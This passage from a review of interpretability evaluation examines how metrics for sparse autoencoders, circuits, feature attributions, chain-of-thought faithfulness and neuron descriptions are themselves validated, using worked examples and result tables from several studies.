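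Steering scores were also very low, with averages for the three language models between 0.13 and 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2. Many latents must have scored at or near zero, which leaves little variation for another score to predict. The low correlation may therefore partly reflect how badly randomly chosen latents steer.

Wang and colleagues then tried to select the latents that steer well. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words, assuming that a latent with little effect on the next word can't steer the text. Keeping only latents with large effects more than doubled the average steering scores, to between 0.29 and 0.40. The tau-b between interpretability and steering scores then fell to −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness are unrelated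 among the latents that steer best.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion, because it replaced the steering score with the percentage improvement from selecting latents. Suppose selection raises a highly interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The more interpretable SAE is still better for steering, even though it improved by 100% and the other by 150%. The interpretability score also described each SAE as a whole, not just the selected latents. The result shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection. To test the paper's conclusion, researchers would have to correlate the interpretability of the selected latents with their steering scores.

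### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For circuits, much of the vocabulary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". This task is known as indirect object identification, or IOI. They judged their circuit on three criteria. Let P be performance on the task, M the full model, C the circuit, and K any set of components in the circuit:

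- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the full model, so P(C) is close to P(M).
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. For every K, removing K should therefore have the same result in both, so P(C without K) is close to P(M without K).
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each component, there is some K such that removing the component as well as K clearly changes the circuit's performance.

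Suppose components a and b can each do the task alone, and component c does nothing:

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| a and b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a, b and c | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit with only a isn't complete, because removing a destroys the circuit's performance but not the model's, which still has b. All three circuits are equally faithful, so we can't use a faithfulness metric to choose between them. The cause is redundancy, which also made sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about feature attributions.

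### How the test affects a circuit's score

Researchers used to judge new circuit-finding methods partly by how much their results overlapped with a circuit already worked out by hand. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov showed in 2024 that overlap is a poor guide to faithfulness. They compared two methods that use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refinement called EAP-IG. Both found circuits that shared many components with the known ones, but EAP's were less faithful.

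To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with zeros, average activations or activations from another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores were very sensitive to apparently minor choices of this kind. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

MIB, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, standardised these choices and scored each method over a range of circuit sizes instead of at one size. For a circuit C, it defines

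f(C) = [P(C) − P(∅)] / [P(M) − P(∅)]

where P(∅) is performance with every connection replaced. An f of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly like the model. One measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The other, the circuit–model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

These measures can rank methods in opposite orders, because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Suppose one method's circuits have an f of 1.2 at every size and another's have 0.95. The first method ranks higher on the performance ratio, but the second is better on distance, because its f is only 0.05 from 1 while the first's is 0.2 away. The performance ratio suits someone looking for the components that help with the task, while the distance suits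 someone who wants to reproduce the model, including its mistakes.

### Misranked circuits

A stricter test of a faithfulness metric is whether it can distinguish the better of two circuits of the same size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 14 tasks. Four of them, including IOI, use pretrained language models with circuits published in earlier work. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small models, each built to contain a known computation.

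Their main faithfulness score compares the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each possible output:

faithfulness = −(average KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The researchers calculated the score on 100 prompts with each of the three replacements: zeros, averages and activations from other prompts.

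The independent standard for which circuit was better was agreement with the full model's answers on another 100 prompts, except on a task about completing years, where it was whether the circuit's answer was correct. Activations from other prompts always replaced signals from outside the circuit when applying this standard. Faithfulness misranks a pair if it ranks the circuit with the lower agreement first.

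The researchers ran four methods for finding circuits 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, which gave 1,680 circuits. Besides EAP and EAP-IG, they used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. Within each task, every circuit had the same size. After removing duplicates, they compared circuits from the same task and method. The next table shows the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked in the pretrained models, counting ties as not misranked:

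| Method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A random score would misrank about half the pairs, so the highest rates are close to chance. Rates were generally lower on InterpBench, at 2.5% to 16.2% with activations from other prompts. Two other scores, based on the gap between right and wrong answers, did about as badly as KL divergence. In the pretrained models, they misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs with activations from other prompts, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

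Most of these mistakes were small. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the circuit ranked higher had, on average, only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less agreement than the other circuit in the pretrained models. On a task with one answer per prompt, one point is a single prompt out of 100, so some of the supposedly better circuits may have been better only on the prompts tested. Across all replacements, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), but the loss was five points or more in only 144 (0.9% of all comparisons).

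Geng and colleagues found larger errors when they made circuits by swapping parts of the published ones for other parts of the model. With activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked only 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the pretrained models, probably because many of these circuits differed greatly in quality. But on the year-completion task, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the researchers used zeros instead. The higher-ranked circuit's accuracy was on average 25.5 points lower, a gap too large to be explained by an unlucky sample of prompts.

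The word "misranking" implies that agreement on answers is the right standard, which is debatable. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a different answer but a KL divergence of only 0.0008, while one that gives them 95% and 5% has the same answer but a KL divergence of 0.80. Someone who wants to know how the model weighs the two names could reasonably prefer the first circuit. When the faithfulness score also uses activations from other prompts, it differs from the standard only in its formula and its sample of prompts. Some misrankings may therefore be disagreements between two specifications of faithfulness.

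The standard also does not identify the true mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. On nine of their ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG had higher average agreement than the circuit known to carry out the computation, and on the tenth both scored 100%. If faithfulness ranked the known circuit above the EAP-IG circuit on any of those nine tasks, the study would count that as a mistake.

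The researchers attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and the replacements change those signals. One circuit may be less affected by the change than the other. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a point and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination gave the circuit with higher agreement the better faithfulness score, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring signals to about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

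This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks first. It is less clear whether distortion explains most misrankings, because the search looked for reversals in one direction and had many attempts. It would help to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. If it could do so as easily, the experiment would mainly show that the rankings are fragile.

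### Scoring components or connections

Researchers also have to decide how much of the model counts as part of the circuit during a test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the discovery method selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. Source-level evaluation made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate, because it restored many connections that the method had removed.

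Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If one circuit contains the connection from component a to component b, and another contains the connection from a to c, source-level evaluation tests the same set of connections for both, so they get identical scores even if only one of them works by itself. A study that uses source-level evaluation can therefore report ties between circuits that edge-level evaluation would clearly separate.

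The choice also affects reference circuits. Geng and colleagues found that copying only the listed connections of an InterpBench circuit could leave out part of its computation, so they kept all outgoing connections from its components. In one task, this increased the circuit from 30 connections to 587. Many of the 587 may be unnecessary, which could help explain why other circuits of the same size matched the model better.

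Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested how much circuits vary when the task stays the same. The task was to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran each extraction three times with different words, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger, but circuits extracted from one band generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

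Repeated extractions from the same band also produced different circuits that worked equally well. Equally faithful circuits can therefore have a low overlap score, which strengthens the case against using overlap to rank them. To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components. The circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure.

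The ranking of discovery methods also varies between studies. In the Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%. In Geng and colleagues' study, EAP-IG did better than ACDC on IOI, with 98.1% average agreement compared with 94.7%. The two studies used different models, tasks and circuit sizes, so the results don't contradict each other, but a method's rank on one task is weak evidence about its rank on another.

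## Testing a metric on explanations whose order is known

If two metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, researchers can't tell from the disagreement alone which metric is right. They can tell if they already know which explanation is better, so they usually make one of them worse on purpose. They build many such pairs and count how often each metric gives the better explanation the better score.

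### Random attributions as the worse explanation

In 2022, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* named this measure diagnosticity. For two explanations u and v of the same output:

diagnosticity = P(the metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

The estimate is the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly. Here is an invented example in which higher scores are better:

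| Pair | Score of the better explanation | Score of the worse one | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No (tie) |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |

The metric's diagnosticity is 3/5, or 0.6. Random scores would give about 0.5. But ties count as failures, so a metric that often gives both explanations the same score can fall far below 0.5 without ever ranking the worse one first.

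For the worse explanation, the researchers gave every word a random importance score. For the better one, they used an established method such as LIME or Integrated Gradients. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two text classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). These are the averages over the datasets:

| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
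| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Correlation between importance and confidence as words return | 73% | 75% |
| Correlation between importance and the effect of removing each word | 67% | 71% |
| Share of words removed before the answer changes | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8% | 10% |

The last metric did so badly mainly because of ties. It can only give scores of 0 or 1, and removing one word rarely changes the answer, so both explanations usually get 0. The study counts ties and errors together, so we can't tell how often the metric ranked the random explanation first.

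Even the best metric failed on about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these failures may come from pairs in the wrong order, because nobody checked that the established method beat the random scores in every pair. The study proves that if the probability of a reversed pair is at most ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by at most ε. For example, if a metric is right 90% of the time but 10% of the pairs are reversed, its estimated diagnosticity is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, rather than 0.9. The researchers had good reason to think ε was small, but they did not measure it.

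A bigger limitation is that random scores make for an easy comparison. The study begins with a film-review sentence for which sufficiency ranked LIME last of four methods, while the share of words removed ranked it first. On the same dataset and kind of model, the two metrics had diagnosticities of 72% and 64%. Both usually rank an established method above random scores, but that doesn't establish which ranking of LIME was correct.

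### Editing a model so that its reason is known

Random words make a poor control for written explanations, because anyone can see that they explain nothing. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit what a model knows, so that they can tell which of two sensible explanations matches it. They call the result causal diagnosticity. Their example works like this:

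1. Take the question "Is Paris the capital of France?"
2. Edit one copy of the model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No".
3. Write an explanation for each copy. The first gives "Berlin is the capital" as the reason for answering "No", and the second names London instead.
4. Score both explanations on the Berlin copy. A good metric gives the Berlin explanation the higher score.
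5. Repeat this for many questions and calculate the share of correct orders.

The two explanations have the same answer and almost the same wording, so a metric can't pass the test by rewarding fluent text. Only the model's edited knowledge makes one explanation better than the other.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiments, they edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. Four of the metrics alter the model's written reasoning and measure how much the probability of its answer changes. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should make little difference if the reasoning is faithful. The other three cut the reasoning short (early answering), replace it with dots (filler tokens) or insert an error (adding mistakes), which should make a large difference. A fifth metric, CC-SHAP, tests whether the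 same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation. The table gives the scores for Qwen and then Gemma:

| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
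| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, though never by much, and the difference was significant in five. Filler tokens did very well on facts with Qwen and much worse than chance with Gemma. On the multi-step questions, no metric was significantly better than chance. But there were only 200 of these questions, so even a metric with a true rate of 0.55 would probably not have reached significance.

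The other two metrics scored close to zero. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer. Since both explanations in a pair lead to "No", they usually help equally and tie. The test therefore shows that simulatability can't identify the model's reason, but not that it fails at what it was designed to measure. The other metric inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Its ratings are also coarse, and that alone can bring a metric's score in this test close to zero. With Qwen on facts, a yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored 0.01, compared with 0.82 for the graded version.

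An edit may also fail to change the model as intended. To check for this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how predictable the two explanations were under each model, assuming that the one matching the edit should be more predictable. Nearly all the pairs about facts passed this check, but fewer than half of the analogies did. The highest score in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94, comes from the analogies, so it is weak evidence for CC-SHAP. The check is rough, because predictability also depends on wording.

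The results also depend on how the researchers make the edit. They repeated the tests on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that changes the model's parameters. On facts, they report a correlation of 0.91 between the metrics' scores under the two kinds of edit. But that figure includes the two metrics that scored near zero both times. Among the other six scores (CC-SHAP has two versions), the correlation is −0.37. The score for filler tokens, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

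### A ladder of damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer tested metrics against several degrees of damage. They used tabular data and represented every explanation as one curve per feature. In a model of house prices, for instance, one curve might show how floor area affects the predicted price. Two of their explanation methods, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), produce such curves directly. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers averaged the importance scores of inputs with similar feature values.

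Their own metric turns the curves into a predictor. It reads each curve at the values of a new input, adds up the effects and compares the total with the model's output:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the totals) / (variance of the model's outputs)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The score can also be negative.

The ladder starts with the intact explanation. The next three rungs add random noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own. The last rung shuffles each curve's values, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. Selbæk and Hammer applied the ladder to all four methods in 1,040 cells, one for each combination of 13 real datasets, four kinds of model and 20 random splits of the data. They then counted how often each metric scored the intact explanation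 above the damaged one:

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| R² of the predictor | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
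| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

The difference between the top two metrics isn't significant (p = 0.37), and the researchers concede that their metric is no better than faithfulness correlation on this test. The test may even favour it slightly, because the damaged curves are the same ones the predictor adds up.

Sparseness and complexity both reward explanations that concentrate importance on a few features. Noise tends to inflate some features more than others, so a damaged explanation can look more concentrated. Both metrics may still measure simplicity well, but a good score on either is not a sign of faithfulness.

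Max-sensitivity has the reverse problem. It measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and it did well here because noise makes the curves jagged. If the researchers had instead damaged the explanations by flattening every curve to zero, the useless explanations would have received a perfect score. A high detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of damage tested.

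Infidelity usually ranked the shuffled explanation above the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mostly tests the size of the importance scores, which shuffling preserves. The type of explanation may also contribute to this result. Suppose a model computes s = 2x, the average x is 0, and the input has x = 3. The feature's contribution is 6, but reducing x by a small amount I lowers the output by 2I, not 6I. Infidelity therefore penalises the correct contribution of 6 and gives a perfect score to a shuffled curve that assigns 2. This fits a proof by Yeh and colleagues that the gradient, here 2, has the best infidelity for tiny changes. Selbæk and Hammer used small changes to test explanations that state contributions, so their result may not be evidence against infidelity with larger changes.

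The ladder also assumes that the intact explanation is good, because damaging a wrong explanation doesn't always make it worse. Suppose an importance score is too high by 3. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the expected squared error from 9 to 10, but about half of the random draws bring the score closer to the truth. Shuffling is even riskier, because if an explanation has every effect reversed, shuffling removes a systematic error and will usually improve it. Selbæk and Hammer encountered such an explanation during development, because LIME's software stores two copies of its results with opposite signs, and reading the wrong one reverses every effect. A metric that correctly ranked the shuffled version higher would have failed the test.

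In the final data, the intact explanations were clearly better on average than the shuffled ones. Their mean R² ranged from 0.54 for LIME to 0.80 for SHAP, while the mean for shuffled explanations was negative for every method. This is reassuring, but it relies on one of the metrics being tested.

### Why metrics that detect damage can still disagree

Within each of the 1,040 cells, Selbæk and Hammer also ranked the four intact methods by each metric and correlated the ranking by R² with the other five:

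| Metric compared with R² | Average detection rate | Average Spearman's rho with R² |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 0.45 |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 0.43 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 0.04 |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 0.01 |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 0.00 |

R² and faithfulness correlation almost always detect damage, yet they agree only moderately about real methods. R² and max-sensitivity hardly agree at all. Metrics can detect damage and still disagree about real methods because the differences between real methods are much smaller. Shuffling lowered a method's average R² by 0.76 to 1.45, whereas SHAP's average was only 0.10 higher than PDP's, and PDP and ALE were 0.01 apart.

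The metrics may disagree because they are noisy. Faithfulness correlation used only 50 random subsets of features, and an error too small to hide the effect of shuffling could easily reverse the ranking of two nearly equal methods. The metrics may also disagree because they measure different properties, all of which get worse when an explanation is badly damaged. Adding noise to a curve makes it both less accurate and less stable, but the more accurate of two real methods isn't necessarily the more stable one. This second reason is more likely for max-sensitivity, which was never meant to measure accuracy.

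Rerunning the metrics would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Researchers could also test smaller amounts of damage, reducing it until a metric detects it only, say, three-quarters of the time, and then compare that amount with the gaps between real methods. If the gaps are smaller, the metric's ranking of those methods means little. Without such a comparison, a detection test can disqualify a faithfulness metric but can't show that the metric is good enough for choosing between two serious methods.

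### Disturbing the input or the model

Hedström and colleagues avoid having to know which explanation is better. Their 2023 framework, MetaQuantus, tests whether a metric ignores small disturbances and reacts to large ones. It disturbs either the input, by adding noise, or the model, by multiplying its weights by random factors. A disturbance is small if the model's answer stays the same and large if the answer changes. Each metric gets four scores between 0 and 1:

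| Disturbance | Change in the metric's scores | Change in order |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Average p-value from a test for a difference | Share of methods that keep their rank |
| Large | 1 minus the average p-value | Share of explanations that score worse than before |

Each metric's overall result is the average of the four. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the ten metrics tested averaged between 0.48 and 0.70. Pixel flipping came first and faithfulness correlation last.

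After small disturbances, a method kept its rank on faithfulness correlation only 33% to 34% of the time. The experiment had three explanation methods, so ranking them at random would give about the same result. Yet this metric did best on Selbæk and Hammer's ladder. The type of data probably explains part of the difference, since a random subset of features is more informative for a table with ten columns than for an image with thousands of pixels. The ranking task was also harder, because the metric had to rank real methods consistently instead of telling an intact explanation from a damaged one.

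The complexity metric ranked the methods in the same order after small disturbances, but only 12% to 23% of explanations scored worse after large ones. A metric can therefore be perfectly consistent and still be a poor measure of quality.

The scoring method makes the averages hard to interpret. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the p-values from comparing them average about 0.5, so even a metric that small disturbances do not bias would normally get 0.5 for similarity instead of 1. Most of the ten metrics scored close to 0.5.

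The other problem is that MetaQuantus assumes a large disturbance makes explanations worse. Randomising a network's weights gives the explanation method a different network to explain, and it may explain that network as faithfully as it explained the original. A faithfulness metric could then be correct to give the same score, but MetaQuantus would mark it down.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

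With descriptions of neurons, researchers can create a worse explanation by changing which inputs the description covers. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, begin with a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. They compare four descriptions on three metrics:

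- **Recall** is the share of the images activating the neuron that fit the description.
- **Precision** is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the neuron.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
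| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as the overly broad "animal", and precision gives it the same score as the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Only IoU ranks the correct description, "pet", above all the others.

The researchers turned this into two general tests. The missing-labels test starts with the list of inputs that fit the correct description and randomly removes half of them. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long. Either change should lower the metric's score. A metric passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. This had to hold for real neurons from image and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

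Only five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the others failed because they work poorly on neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and a description fits those 100 texts and 100 others. A perfect description would score 1 on both IoU and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive texts. This description's IoU is only 0.5, but its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it is wrong about just 100 of the 99,900 inactive texts. The detection and fuzzing scores for SAE latents are also balanced accuracies, so they may have the same weakness.

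Whether a metric passes also depends on the choice of inputs. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed when half of them came from those that activate the neuron most, a common way to save computation. With that sampling, the extra labels lowered the score enough for only 60% of the real neurons. Showing people only the most activating inputs and asking whether the description fits amounts to measuring recall, which never fell in the extra-labels test.

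Halving or doubling a list at random is an artificial mistake, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got nearly the same results. But the changes are large, and the researchers treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. A metric can also fail even when it gets the order right. In the example above, balanced accuracy still ranks the correct description first, but by so little that noise could easily reverse the order.

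They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function is known, such as the output units of image classifiers, each of which represents one class. They measured how well each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for guessing. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and IoU both scored 0.81, hardly better than precision, which scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test. Passing the label tests therefore doesn't guarantee a large advantage in practice. Training forces output units to represent single classes, so these results may not carry over to neurons inside a network that respond to several things.

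### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A negative control is a comparison item that should do badly if a measurement works. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such controls for SAEs by preventing part of each SAE from learning. One control had random, fixed decoder directions. Another had a random, fixed encoder, which largely determines when each latent is active. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The researchers summarise the results as follows:

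| Evaluation | Fully trained SAEs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They conclude that the controls match the trained SAEs, so good scores don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. "Match" is a little strong, since the trained SAEs did better on three of the four evaluations. The gap of 0.03 on automated interpretability may be real, because it is about twice the smallest reliable gap in Chanin's audit of other SAEs. But a score of 0.90 is only 0.03 above what a partly random SAE can achieve, so a reader who doesn't know the control's score will probably be too impressed by it.

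The order of these SAEs is less certain than it looks, because the controls still learned a great deal. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn when to use each direction. Even under the limit of 0.8, a decoder direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Similar scores could therefore mean that the evaluations are insensitive, or that the controls learned almost as much as the trained SAEs. Chanin's test is some evidence that RAVEL is sensitive, because shuffling the decoder directions lowered the score considerably. But the encoder in that test could not adapt to the shuffled directions, whereas an encoder trained with random directions can adapt to them.

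Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and a feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction was close enough to it. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a version with common and rare features, four architectures each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

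In these data, reconstruction is a very poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. It is uncertain how far this result applies to language models. Changing only how often the features occur cut TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%, and nobody knows which artificial data, if any, resemble a real model's features. The same doubt applies to the synthetic features in Chanin's audit.

### A model expected to be more faithful

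*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, from May 2026, tested metrics for written reasoning on whole models. The gradient metric for necessity ranked two models in the order the researchers expected, but the metric that blocks a model's attention ranked them in the opposite order.

This is weaker evidence than a count over hundreds of pairs. With only two models, a metric that assigned scores at random would pass half the time, and at least one of two such metrics would pass 75% of the time. The researchers then used gradients as their primary measure, so the same comparison can't also independently confirm that gradients work. They also only expected the models to fall in this order, whereas the Berlin edit deliberately creates the difference it tests for. If their expectation was wrong, the blocking metric was the one that ordered the models correctly.

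A stronger test would use many pairs of models and build the difference into each pair. For example, researchers could train one model on problems where a number needed for the answer appears only in the written reasoning, and another on the same problems with the number also in the question. The first model can't answer correctly without using its reasoning, so a metric for necessity should rank it higher. Researchers would still have to check that the second model takes the number from the question.

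## Testing a metric against human judgement

Deliberately damaging an explanation can show whether a metric detects the damage, but not whether people would find one of two real explanations clearer or more useful. To test that, researchers compare the metric's scores with people's ratings, predictions, decisions or labels. These four kinds of human data measure different properties, so a metric can agree with one and not with another.

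### Four kinds of human reference

| Reference | What people do | What makes an answer right | What it can validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Say how clear, sensible or satisfying an explanation is | Nothing, because the opinion is the measurement | Plausibility |
| Predictions | Predict when a unit is active or what a model will answer | The model's actual behaviour | Usefulness for predicting the model |
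| Decisions | Use the explanation in a task, such as spotting fraud | The true answer in the task | Usefulness for that task |
| Expert labels | Mark the relevant part of an image, or reasoning that looks unfaithful | The experts' judgement | Agreement with experts, given what they could observe |

Ratings can't validate faithfulness if the raters don't know how the model works. In the earlier example of a model that recognises ships by the water around them, most raters would probably prefer a saliency map that highlights the ship. A metric that agreed with them would favour the unfaithful map. Adding raters would make the average rating more precise but no more relevant, because none of them knows how the model works.

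Predictions are a better test because the researcher can check them against the model. But a wrong explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Ships and water usually appear together in ordinary photographs, so "the model detects ships" predicts the model's output almost as well as "the model detects water". To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher would need photographs of ships in dry docks and of water without ships.

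### Designing the comparison

The explanations that people judge should cover the metric's whole range. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* grouped the available explanations by their scores on seven metrics, then sampled from every group. A random sample might have contained few explanations with unusual scores.

Each explanation also needs several raters, because individual opinions vary. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, the formulas given earlier imply that a perfect metric would have a correlation of only 0.45 with that person's ratings, but 0.58 with the average of two people's and 0.93 with the average of 24 people's. Rater agreement therefore limits how well a metric can score, but a metric's correlation with a group average can exceed the correlation between two individuals. A fairer benchmark is how well one person's ratings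 match the average of everyone else's.

A baseline without the explanation shows how well people can do the task anyway. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters, using a popular test for units in image models. Participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out images that shared features with the weakly activating examples.

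In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, by about 26 points to 23. The gap is small and both baselines are uncertain, so neither ranking is reliable.

Finally, researchers should test a metric on datasets they didn't use to choose it, because the best of many candidates usually performs worse on new data. The study of counterfactual explanations tested all 127 combinations of its seven metrics as predictors of human ratings. In the example it describes in detail, the best combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction, while the average combination explained about 7%.

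### Weak agreement for attributions and counterfactuals

An early test used heatmaps for images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people an image, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked them whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap. The researchers compared people's accuracy with three metrics of how well a heatmap matched a box annotators had drawn around the object.

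The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for the method GradCAM on ImageNet photographs. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on photographs of dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both kinds of photograph.

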